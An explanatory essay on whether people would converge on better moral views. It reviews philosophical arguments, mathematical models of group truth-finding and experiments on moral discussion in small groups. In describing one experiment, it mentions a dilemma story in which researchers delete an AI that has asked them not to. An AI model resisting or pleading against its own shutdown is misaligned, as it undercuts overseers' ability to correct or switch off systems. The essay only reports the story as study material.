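But a failure to converge is a serious problem only if one disagreement can ruin the result, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption about narrow targets implies. If a future that falls slightly short of someone's ideal is still almost as good, people can disagree about many details and be happy with the same future. Most institutions don't need anything like full agreement either. For example, citizens can run a school system together without agreeing on what happiness is.

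The argument about realism is more speculative, because nobody knows how strange the moral truth would be. Moral beliefs often fail to motivate people, as Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey of ethicists and meat-eating suggests, but many people in Britain gave up slave-grown sugar once abolitionists persuaded them.

Even with superintelligent advisers, people might not be motivated to question their moral views or act on better ones. Politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a programme, not whether it is mistaken. Forethought's essay also gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for a partner. The buyer might suspect that they would spend the money differently after countless years of ethical reflection, and still buy the present.

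Wealth would not necessarily make people more altruistic either, even though in theory people who have everything they want for themselves should spend the rest of their money on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. Some selfish desires, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival, also have no natural limit.

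The two authors think it fairly unlikely that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, because shared human preferences are too weak to settle so many details. If humans do converge, the authors think the cause is more likely to be something that would also affect very different minds, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. AI systems could in principle test this. If systems with very different designs and no common training in human ethics independently reached the same moral conclusions, that would be strong evidence of such a cause. Agreement among systems that learned from the same human writing would be much weaker evidence.

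### Choosing an ideal self

Carlsmith has long been attracted to the reflection reading of "better view", but he thinks there may be no single answer to what a person would conclude on reflection, because there are many ways to idealise someone.

Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, whose brain would need to be roughly the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and cannot explain why in terms that Carlsmith could understand. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. A moral realist could say that one of them is closer to the truth. But if what is valuable for Carlsmith is whatever his ideal self would value, he first has to decide whether galaxy Joe is his ideal self or a different person whose values have gone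 wrong.

Less exotic cases raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. She would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among procedures. The first is to use one that is right for everybody, such as giving people all the facts. But the facts do not determine how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. The second is to let people use the procedure they favour now, but they may favour several, or come to regret their choice. The third is to use whichever procedure they would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, like asking a group to choose a voting system by using the best one. It also rules out very little, since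 a successfully brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

Choosing a procedure is therefore a value judgement. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot leave every decision to an imaginary better self and must partly create their values by choosing. Torges makes much the same point about simulating a person's future.

Different procedures may still lead to many of the same conclusions. Carlsmith expects that none of his plausible ideal selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. This overlap may be enough for a society to avoid the worst moral views, but not to identify the best ones.

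Researchers could test how much the procedure matters by having similar groups read the same books in different orders, or consult advisers with different styles of reasoning. If the groups ended up with much the same views, Carlsmith's problem would be less serious in practice. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers suggest that the groups might end up with different views, though answering questions about a few dilemmas is very different from years of reflection.

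### Planning for lasting disagreement

Some philosophers think aiming for convergence is a mistake. The American pragmatist Richard Rorty compared moral progress to sewing together "a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt", rather than to getting a clearer view of something true and deep. On this picture, moral progress can join people together without making their views match.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) develop Rorty's idea in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their main concern is how AI systems should behave among people with different values. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel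 lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think people can likewise study ethics and AI safety without assuming convergence.

Leibo and colleagues borrow Scott Alexander's distinction between mistake theory and conflict theory. A mistake theorist thinks people disagree because someone is mistaken. A conflict theorist thinks they may disagree because their interests or ways of life are incompatible. For example, people in different societies may think it fair to share things equally, or according to need, effort or rank. Leibo and colleagues accept that information can settle some disputes, but they cite research suggesting that many others persist even when people have more education, information and time to think.

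They also argue that people learn most of their norms from others without knowing what the norms are for. We punish someone who breaks a pointless rule much as we punish someone who breaks an important one, so it is hard to tell which of our own rules matter. If this is true, a person's confidence that any reasonable stranger would accept a rule is weak evidence that they would.

They think societies stay together because they have ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. The loser of a lawsuit can think the judge was wrong and still obey, because the court followed a fair procedure. They recommend letting communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, giving the systems more information about the setting they are used in, updating them in response to feedback, and dividing control among many overlapping authorities. A society could organise other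 institutions similarly, for example by letting towns set different rules and providing courts for disputes between them.

This proposal makes sense even if convergence is possible. A society that prepares for lasting disagreement loses fairly little if people later agree. But if it relies on agreement that never comes, it may have no peaceful way to settle disputes, and whoever claims to know the answer may be tempted to impose it. This is a strong reason to keep courts and elections.

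A society can manage conflict well and still be very unjust. The British Empire of 1750 had courts, a legislature and plenty of compromise, mostly among people who were content to let slavery continue. If each community keeps its own norms, people who suffer within one need some way to appeal to the others. Leibo and colleagues accept some limits, such as condemning war crimes, but regard them as practical rules for protecting coexistence. Such rules can forbid practices that start wars, but they give less reason to object to a cruel practice that doesn't threaten coexistence.

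Leibo and colleagues' evidence for lasting disagreement is limited too. No one has observed people under ideal conditions, so disagreement among educated people today does not show what would happen after much better reflection. We would learn more by improving the conditions step by step. If people's views kept converging as they gained information, time and freedom from pressure, that would support the optimists about convergence. If views stopped converging while people still disagreed deeply, Leibo and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

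People can still be learning when a disagreement lasts. Ross (2020), in *How intellectual communities progress*, argues that a community of researchers can make partial progress before it reaches agreement, by asking better questions, finding new evidence or becoming more confident in the right answer. People who disagree about euthanasia could make progress by asking better questions or finding new evidence, even if neither side wins.

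### Moral trade

People who disagree about ethics can sometimes make a moral trade, in which each side gets more of what it thinks morally important. Ord, in *Moral Trade* (2015), compares this to two children who swap packed lunches because each prefers the other's. *Moral trade*, an EA Forum Wiki entry, gives the example of Greg, who strongly wants Paul to become a vegetarian, and Paul, who wants Greg to give more to the poor. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Greg gives 1% of his income to an anti-poverty charity. Both think the trade has made the world better, though neither has changed his mind about ethics.

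Greg and Paul have to trust each other, as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014). Greg cannot watch everything Paul eats. He also has to believe that Paul was not about to become a vegetarian anyway, or Greg will have paid for nothing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is the most likely route to a nearly ideal future if only some people arrive at the correct view. For example, one group might want a pleasant, fairly conventional society, and another might want as much happiness as possible across the universe. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy that people can reach, and both would get almost everything they want. Groups can also combine their aims. If one cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would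 on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. After working through the essay's arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

Trade works less well when two groups want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. People who worship different gods may have more to gain by trading with an environmentalist than with each other, because nobody can build a temple that satisfies both religions. The results also depend on what each side has to offer, so trade gives influence to people with resources, whether or not their moral views are better. When Parliament compensated slaveowners for emancipation, enslaved people received no compensation, because the law gave them nothing to bargain with.

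Threats are a greater danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to treat animals cruelly unless Bob gives her money. Whether he pays or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with better moral views may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

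Even rare threats could do great damage if someone carried them out. Suppose people spend 99% of the world's resources on things Bob values and 1% on carrying out threats against him. If a given amount of resources can do 99 times as much harm as good by his standards, the 1% cancels out all the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth and are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system strong enough to prevent them.

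They expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts much easier to enforce, which would show whether mistrust is the main obstacle to moral trade. If people with reliable contracts still made few moral trades, compromise would be a poor substitute for agreement. But Alice could also use such a contract to commit to her threat, so a society would need rules against extortion before making these contracts available.

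## What mathematical models say about when groups find the truth

A moral trade lets people gain from a disagreement without settling it. To settle it, they have to combine what each of them knows, and mathematicians, philosophers and economists have modeled when this works. The models leave out most of what happens in a real debate, but their assumptions are explicit, so a designer can ask whether they hold for moral questions.

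### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result comes from the French philosopher Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that every member has the same chance of voting correctly, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. A majority vote is then more reliable than any single member, and its reliability rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

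| Chance that each member is right | Chance that a majority of 11 is right | Chance that a majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

If members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. The wrong side may win a majority of a few tosses by luck, but it almost never wins a majority of many. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

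The theorem therefore supports majority rule only on questions that people get right more often than not. In 1958, when 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, asking more of them would have made the majority more certain to be wrong. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) lists two further assumptions, that voters want the same outcome and that they vote for the option they believe to be correct. The first assumption did not hold between planters who wanted to protect their property and the people they had enslaved.

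### Why shared prejudice breaks the theorem

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes usually have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods. In Buchanan's example, every respected adult in a town teaches that a minority is dangerous. If a thousand people who grew up there vote in secret on how to treat the minority, they mostly repeat what a few adults taught them.

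Suppose a society's upbringing is sound on 75% of moral questions and misleading on the other 25%. Each person is right 70% of the time on the sound questions and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. Each person is then right 60% of the time overall, as in the top row of the table. But a majority vote among 11 people is right only 71% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 people is right 75% of the time. Adding more voters does not help, because nearly every large majority is wrong on the misleading questions.

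The encyclopedia concludes that the theorem's two main assumptions, that people judge independently and that each is more often right than wrong, almost never hold together in realistic cases. Among people with the same upbringing, the remaining differences in judgment could well be independent, but if that upbringing was misleading, each person is more often wrong than right. A large group can still be more reliable than a small one, provided that people are more often well placed to judge than badly placed, but it cannot be more reliable than the influences its members share.

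Dietrich and List suggest in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors are in this position in every courtroom, because they all hear the same evidence. More jurors may interpret that evidence better, but they cannot supply what the witnesses left out. For a moral question, adding people with different experiences is therefore more useful than adding more people with similar ones. In 1750, a poll of a hundred Britons and a hundred enslaved Jamaicans would probably have been a better guide to the ethics of slavery than a poll of a million Britons.

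The formula for giving better judges more weight also assumes independence, so shared prejudice undermines it too. Discussion makes people's votes more alike, because they come to rely on the same sources, but it can also make each person more likely to be right. According to the encyclopedia, discussion can be expected to improve judgment in most cases, though people also spread misleading evidence and follow bad leaders.

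### Who decides the consensus

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of people who, unlike Condorcet's voters, talk to one another. Each person has an opinion, written as a number, and gives a trust weight to everyone, including themselves. Each person's weights add up to 1. In every round, everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of all the opinions from the round before. If each row of the trust matrix T holds one person's weights, and p is the list of current opinions, the new list is T × p.

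Suppose that A, B and C are discussing whether caning is wrong, where 0 means certainly not and 1 means certainly. They give one another these weights:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A starts at 0, and B and C start at 1. After one round A is at 0.2 and the others are at 0.6. After two rounds A is at 0.28 and the others are at 0.44. All three eventually settle at one third.

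A person's long-run influence is the weight of their starting opinion in the final consensus. These influences, written as a row *s* that adds up to 1, satisfy the equation *s* = *s*T. Each person's influence is therefore the sum, over everyone in the group, of that member's influence times their trust in the person. Here A has two thirds of the influence, and B and C have one sixth each. The equation holds for A because 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 2/3.

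A's accuracy plays no part in this calculation. If caning is wrong, B and C started with the right answer and ended up closer to A's error, even though they both trust themselves more than they trust A. A prevails because he gives the others only 0.2 of his attention, while each of them gives him 0.4. If he also gave them 0.4, split equally, his influence would fall to one half. So in this model, people gain influence just by being stubborn.

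*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) shows when this kind of averaging leads a large society to the truth. In its model, everyone starts with the truth plus a random error, and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Provided opinions settle, they approach the truth as the society grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, that person's error continues to affect the final opinions however large the society becomes.

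Suppose a village has *n* people, one of them a preacher. Everyone else divides their attention equally between themselves and the preacher, who listens equally to everybody, himself included. The preacher's influence is *n* / (3*n* − 2), which is about one third whether the village has thirty people or thirty million. Golub and Jackson show that a small group can mislead a society of any size if everyone gives it at least some minimum share of attention, directly or through others. The editors of a few national newspapers could be such a group.

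In this model, how quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they are right. Even a perfectly balanced society can only average its members' initial opinions, so if those all lean the same way, the consensus will too. People also never adjust how much they trust each other, so they keep trusting a preacher who has misled them.

### Camps, and a small pull towards the truth

In practice, people often stop listening to anyone whose views are too far from their own. Hegselmann and Krause modeled this behavior in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*. In each round, everyone averages only the opinions within a fixed distance of their own.

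Suppose four people hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and in each round everyone adopts the average of all opinions within 0.3 of their own. After one round, the first two are both at 0.1 and the others are both at 0.9. The two pairs are still too far apart to influence each other, so their opinions never change again. With enough tolerance for distant opinions, all four would have reached a consensus. But in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) admits that he and Krause were wrong to think that greater tolerance brings people together smoothly. The outcome changes chaotically as tolerance increases, and a slightly more tolerant group can end up more divided.

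In *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, Hegselmann and Krause (2006) added a pull towards the truth. Each person's new opinion is partly the average of nearby opinions and partly the truth, as if evidence kept moving them towards it. They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, everyone reaches the truth if everyone feels this pull, however small.

If the truth in the example is 1 and has a weight of 10%, both camps now drift upwards, and the lower one moves faster because it is further from 1. After ten rounds the camps are less than 0.3 apart, so they begin to listen to each other again, and all four people approach 1.

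Hegselmann and Krause also proved that under certain conditions a single truth seeker can lead everyone to the truth. Suppose only the person who started at 0.2 feels the 10% pull. She moves slowly enough for her companion to keep listening to her, and he follows her upward until they meet the other camp. All four then approach 1. But if the pull on her is 50%, she jumps to 0.55 in the first round, while he moves only to 0.1. Their opinions are now too far apart for him to listen to her, so he stays at 0.1 forever.

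This may help explain why reformers whose moral views are ahead of most people's often ask for less than they think is right. Wilberforce's proposal to end the slave trade but keep slavery for a while was perhaps close enough to ordinary opinion for Parliament to listen. However, the model leaves out the people who suffer while reformers wait for others to change their minds.

### When communication ends inquiry too early

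More communication can also do harm by spreading unlucky results to everyone. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, doctors choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact slightly better. In each round, every doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better, observes how her patients do and tells her colleagues. If unlucky results lead all the doctors to stop using the new treatment, they learn nothing more about it.

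If every doctor hears every result, a few early failures can persuade all of them to abandon the new treatment, and they never find out that it was better. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours, the bad news travels slowly, so some doctors are still using the new treatment when better results come in. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups reached the right answer more often than fully connected ones, but they took longer.

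He later called the benefit "transient diversity", because the disagreement has to last long enough for people to test both options, but it also has to end. Stubbornness can produce it too, but a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may stay divided for too long.

Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and for decades few researchers pursued the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the idea was right. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later ran simulations in which limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, for instance because the options were nearly equal or there was little data. On easier problems, groups did better when their members shared everything.

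Moral trials are often hard in this way. A town that replaces caning with detention might have a bad year for unrelated reasons. If every other town hears about it and cancels its own trial, nobody will learn whether detention works. Having their own meetings and standards gave the Quakers room to develop their opposition to slavery before most Britons took any interest. But isolation can also protect an error. Colonial planters talked mostly to one another too, and they did not come to oppose slavery.

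### Jurors who argue

Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, proved a jury theorem for people who discuss evidence before they decide. Each item of evidence supports one of two options, and the better option is the one with more items on its side. Each person starts with the same number of items, drawn at random, and favours the option that most of their items support. The group then votes. Anyone who disagrees with the majority reveals all their evidence for their own side, everyone takes it into account, and the group votes again. This repeats until no dissenter has anything new to reveal.

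Suppose that there are 100 items, 60 in favour of banning caning and 40 in favour of keeping it. If the group is large enough, the theorem gives these results for odd numbers of starting items:

| Items each person starts with | First vote | Second vote | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | Ban | Keep | Keep |
| 41 to 63 | Ban | Keep | Ban |
| 69 or more | Ban | No change | Ban |

Most people start out with the correct view, in favour of the ban, and each has 39 items supporting it. The minority has all 40 items for caning between them and reveals them. Nobody has more than 39 items for the ban, so everyone switches sides. With no one left to dissent, the discussion ends before anyone has revealed an item for the ban, and the whole group now holds the wrong view.

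With a few more items each, some people start with more than 40 items for the ban, and the evidence for caning does not change their minds. When the rest of the group switches to caning, these people become the dissenters, so they reveal their evidence and the group returns to the ban. With 69 or more items each, most people know enough to support the ban throughout. The theorem does not determine the outcome for 65 or 67 items each.

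The condition that the group be large enough matters a great deal. With 41 items each, a person holds out only if every item favours the ban, which would happen to about one person in ten trillion. With 59 items each, about one person in 58 holds out. In a committee of a hundred, each member would therefore need to start with well over half of all the evidence for the committee to be fairly safe. Bauer and Haret say the range in which discussion does badly is perhaps the more realistic one.

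They also ran simulations in which some evidence was easier to find. When people start with little evidence and all of it is equally easy to find, the group almost always ends up wrong. It does much better when evidence for the better option is somewhat harder to find. Supporters of that option then start as a minority, so they are the ones who present their evidence.

This result comes from the rule that only dissenters speak. If the group had to look for evidence against its decision even after everyone agreed, it would hear the 60 items for the ban. A devil's advocate of the kind Mill mentions could draw out this evidence, and the model suggests that a group needs one most when it has just become unanimous.

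Bauer and Haret acknowledge that their model leaves out strategic behaviour and people's ability to reject evidence. The model also gives every item of evidence equal weight, a limitation that matters more in ethics. Defenders of slavery had a reply to almost every complaint, so a simple count of arguments might have favoured them.

### People who hide what they think

Dissenters may also keep quiet about their views. *Improving Deliberations by Reducing Misrepresentation effects* (Imbert, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 2018) models a committee whose members speak in turn. Each member has a private view between 0 and 1, but can say only "no", which counts as 0.25, or "yes", which counts as 0.75. Each member after the first takes a weighted average of their private view and the average answer so far, then gives whichever answer is closer to the result. The weight on the others' answers is called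 the misrepresentation rate.

Suppose this rate is 0.5 and the first speaker says yes. The second speaker leans towards no, with a private view of 0.4. The mixture is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.575, so she says yes too. The third speaker then hears two people in favour, even though nobody's private view has changed.

Imbert and colleagues compared the spoken majority with the result of a secret ballot. When five people spoke once each in random order, the two results differed in 2% of cases at a rate of 0.1, 16% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.7. A spoken vote unrelated to people's private views would differ from the ballot in 50% of cases. Above a rate of two thirds, everyone repeats the first speaker.

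Having members speak in more than one round helps, because early speakers hear later dissent and may change their answers. At a rate of 0.5, three rounds reduced the distortion in a group of five to little more than a third of its original level, and rounds beyond the third made no difference. Random speaking order also helps. When members spoke in order of their views, as they might if friends sat together, the distortion after one round was up to 2.5 times as high as with random order.

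One open dissenter also makes it easier for the next dissenter to be honest. At the same rate, if the first four speakers agree, a fifth speaker who privately disagrees hides it half the time. If the fourth speaker dissented, the fifth hides it a quarter of the time. Letting people give more precise answers, such as "probably yes", reduces distortion from 31% to about 10% when the rate is 0.7, but increases it from about 1% to between 3% and 4% when the rate is 0.3. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2024), in *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures*, propose a way of taking spoken votes that almost eliminates the distortion.

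People probably misrepresent their views more in moral disputes than in most technical ones. Someone who defends an unpopular moral view may lose friends or a job, a greater risk than the argument an engineer faces for doubting a bridge design. In the model, when the pressure to conform is fairly high, reducing it even slightly has a large effect, so protecting dissenters may be well worth the effort.

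### If morality supplies no right answer, or no sign of one

These models can show that a group finds the truth only if there is a right answer and people have some evidence of it, even if that evidence is weak. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. Moral questions may have no right answer, or people may have no way of detecting it.

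Suppose there are moral truths but people have no evidence about them. If people guess independently on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time, and so is the majority, however large the group. Averaging their opinions wouldn't help either. In practice, their views would come from upbringing and self-interest, so they could easily all make the same mistake.

Hegselmann and Krause's theorem applies whether people are pulled towards the truth or towards something else. If everyone feels a slight but constant pull towards whatever suits newspaper owners, everyone ends up agreeing with the owners. A society therefore cannot tell from consensus alone whether truth or money produced it.

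Practical trials give people some of the kind of evidence that Zollman's doctors get from their patients, but mainly about a policy's effects. Communication can also do harm when the records are biased. If planters keep all the accounts, for example, sharing them more widely will only spread the planters' errors.

Anti-realists can still use some of these models if they have another standard of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems do not need mind-independent moral facts. A standard that a society has constructed is enough, provided that it exists before the group decides. The theorems therefore do not apply to the version of Kitcher's ideal conversation in which a view is better because the conversation produced it, since a majority would have nothing to be right about until the conversation ended.

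On the reflection reading, the right answer may differ from one person to the next. The encyclopedia describes theorems for voters who each try to find their own right answer. Under assumptions like Condorcet's, a majority vote tends to find the option that is right for most of them, but that option could still be terrible for everyone else. If most people in a society would endorse slavery even after reflection, an accurate vote would keep it. Some versions of the theorem take into account how much is at stake for each person, but this would help enslaved people only if they could vote.

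Models can show how people come to agree even when there is no right answer. *Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation* (Ben Zvi, Leizerovich and Talmon, 2021) describes a group in which everyone moves a little closer to the winner of each vote until they all hold the same view. If the winner is the position with the smallest total distance from everyone's views, the first winner keeps winning until everyone supports it, so the discussion makes the decision more acceptable without changing it. *Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens* (Lambert-Mogiliansky and Frérot, 2025) shows that people can reach consensus without learning anything new about the question, but they must be willing to try out one another's ways of thinking, and they need a facilitator.

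Even if no opinion is correct, DeGroot's model shows whose starting opinions determine the consensus, which matters for fairness. Bauer and Haret's model still gives a reason to keep discussing after everyone agrees, because people who want to know what they would think with full information need to hear the arguments nobody has made yet.

The misrepresentation model still applies to moral questions because it compares what people say with what they privately think, whether or not they are right. For the same reason, it cannot show that honest committees reach better moral views. In 1958, for example, a random speaking order and three rounds of discussion would have helped most American committees report accurately that their members disapproved of interracial marriage.

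## Whether the better argument wins in moral discussion

The jurors in Bauer and Haret's model change their minds whenever the evidence they have heard favours the other side. Real people might instead follow the majority or the most confident speaker, or refuse to change their minds. Psychologists have studied small groups for decades and found that who prevails depends heavily on the kind of question the group discusses.

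### Problems with answers a group can check

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale by how well someone can demonstrate the correct answer. The scale runs from "intellective" tasks, such as solving an equation, to "judgmental" tasks, such as picking the winner of a beauty contest, where nobody can demonstrate a correct answer. One member who has solved an equation can often persuade the whole group, but in a beauty contest the majority usually decides. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) applies this scale to ethics.

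In 1986, Laughlin and Ellis set out what makes an answer demonstrable. The group must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when they see it. The member who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to show them why it is right.

Suppose each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle alone, and people form groups of five at random. If one correct member is always enough, 67% of groups will succeed, because 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. If a correct member needs at least one ally, as Laughlin found on less demonstrable problems such as vocabulary questions, 26% will succeed. If the majority decides, 6% will succeed.

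A well-known logic puzzle shows how much discussion can help. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone solved a puzzle of this type, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If 9% of group members had started with the right answer, only about four groups in ten would have included one of them, so some groups must have worked it out together.

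The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people reason better in groups because reasoning evolved for arguing with others. People are biased and lazy when looking for reasons for their own views, but more demanding about other people's reasons. Someone who thinks alone may therefore never meet a serious objection. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they give the example of Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal while owning nearly two hundred slaves, and used his learning to argue that Black people were inferior.

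### Where moral questions fall

To test whether discussion also improves moral views, researchers need to know which views are better. Mercier and Sperber avoid this problem by looking at questions on which adults agree and children do not. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen told nine-year-olds about John, who opens a door and accidentally smashes six cups behind it, and David, who breaks one cup while trying to take some sweets. Most of the children thought John was naughtier. But when two children who disagreed discussed the stories, they were five times more likely to agree that David was naughtier.

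In this case the adult answer is surely right, and the children seem to have found the better reason persuasive. But the method measures movement towards what adults already think. By that measure, white American children in 1958 who talked one another into disapproving of interracial marriage would also have counted as improving.

Adults can be much harder to persuade. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants condemned this and gave nine reasons on average. The interviewer rebutted every reason, but most of these participants did not change their minds. Haidt concluded that intuition and emotion drive moral judgment, and that people mostly make up their reasons afterwards.

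Mercier and Sperber reply that it can be rational to keep a view after losing an argument, because people have intuitions they cannot put into words and may reasonably believe that someone better informed could answer the argument. Mercier and Sperber also expect people to be more open to argument on most moral questions than on incest. Their reply is fair, but a planter who lost every argument about slavery could have defended his view in the same way.

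Moral questions meet some of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, since people can demonstrate factual errors and contradictions. But the members of a group may lack the shared system they need to settle their other moral disagreements. As Keshmirian points out, moral theories supply such systems, but even ethicists have not agreed on one. Still, moral disputes are not just matters of taste. People expect reasons for a moral claim, whereas hardly anyone tries to argue a friend into preferring apples to pineapples.

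People also disagree about what they are doing when they discuss morality. In the research Keshmirian reviews, most people treat some moral claims as matters of fact and others as closer to preferences, and they are more likely to doubt that a controversial question has a correct answer. If two members of an ethics committee are looking for the truth and three want a fair compromise, the two may have a better argument that the others consider irrelevant.

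### How groups of three reached agreement

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, ran an experiment at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and analysed the answers of 3,288 audience members in 1,096 groups of three. Participants heard four stories, rated from 0 to 10 how acceptable the behaviour in each was, and rated their confidence. In one story, a couple end a pregnancy in its twentieth week. In another, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. The others were a version of Haidt's story about the siblings and a case in which researchers delete an artificial intelligence that has asked them not to. Each group then had two minutes per story to agree on a rating, or to write an X if it could not. Finally, everyone gave a new rating privately.

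Between 34% and 56% of people chose 0 or 10 at the start, depending on the story. Even so, Navajas and colleagues' figures imply that about 73% of the discussions ended in agreement. Groups whose members started further apart agreed less often.

Agreement was also more likely when the person in the middle was confident and the people on either side were not. Navajas and colleagues call people who are confident in a middling rating "confident grays". Most people who gave middling ratings were less confident than people at the extremes, but 29% of those who chose 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more. The person in the middle had the most influence on the group's rating, and had even more when confident. Navajas and colleagues think confident grays act as mediators. People at each extreme also moved privately towards the other extreme, but only in groups that agreed.

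A smaller study, with 194 groups at a TED conference in Vancouver, found much the same pattern of agreement. But the researchers did not assign people to be confident or moderate, so something else about these people or their groups might explain the result. A control experiment with 98 students, who rated the stories twice without discussing them, also suggests that some of the convergence came from people giving less extreme answers the second time. This effect cannot explain most of the convergence, since 13% of people with extreme ratings changed them without discussion, compared with 46% after discussion.

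The story about the siblings can be roughly compared with Haidt's interviews. Its average rating rose from 2.3 to 3.0 after discussion, and its median rose from 0 to 2. Many people therefore softened a judgment that Haidt's participants had mostly kept, though students who started with low ratings also raised them by about 0.3 without discussion.

A mediator can help a group agree, but that doesn't show that the better argument won, because the middle position depends on who is in the group. In a group with a planter, an abolitionist and someone who wanted kinder masters, the confident moderate would have been the third person, who still defended slavery. Condorcet and Wilberforce also took positions between those of the planters and the enslaved, and both were wrong to want slavery to continue for a while.

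### A shift towards the greater good

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, compared what people say about moral dilemmas in a group with what they think beforehand and afterwards. In each dilemma, someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. For example, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but ignores it to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would tend to approve if the benefits were large enough.

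In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five rated 16 such decisions from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group then had three minutes to discuss each of eight decisions and agree on a rating. Afterwards, everyone rated all 16 decisions again, alone. The second experiment used eight of the stories, with 70 people in 15 groups who met by video call.

Keshmirian's dissertation reports that in the first experiment the average rating rose from 3.99 in private to 4.25 in groups. Afterwards, people's private ratings did not differ detectably from their original ones. In the second experiment, the average was 3.87 in private, then 4.11 in groups, then 4.01 in private again. The final average did not differ significantly from either of the earlier two, so it is unclear whether part of the shift lasted in this experiment.

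Keshmirian and her co-authors suggest that being in a group makes people less anxious about approving of breaking a rule. In the second experiment, people reported less anxiety after the group discussion than before it. But they reported even less after their final private ratings, when their approval had, if anything, fallen. If lower anxiety had caused the rise in approval, approval should have stayed up or risen further.

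*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, a follow-up study, also counts against the idea that people in groups are less bothered by breaking rules. It used a statistical model to separate concern for consequences, concern for moral rules, and reluctance to act at all. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but did not differ from them in concern for moral rules or reluctance to act.

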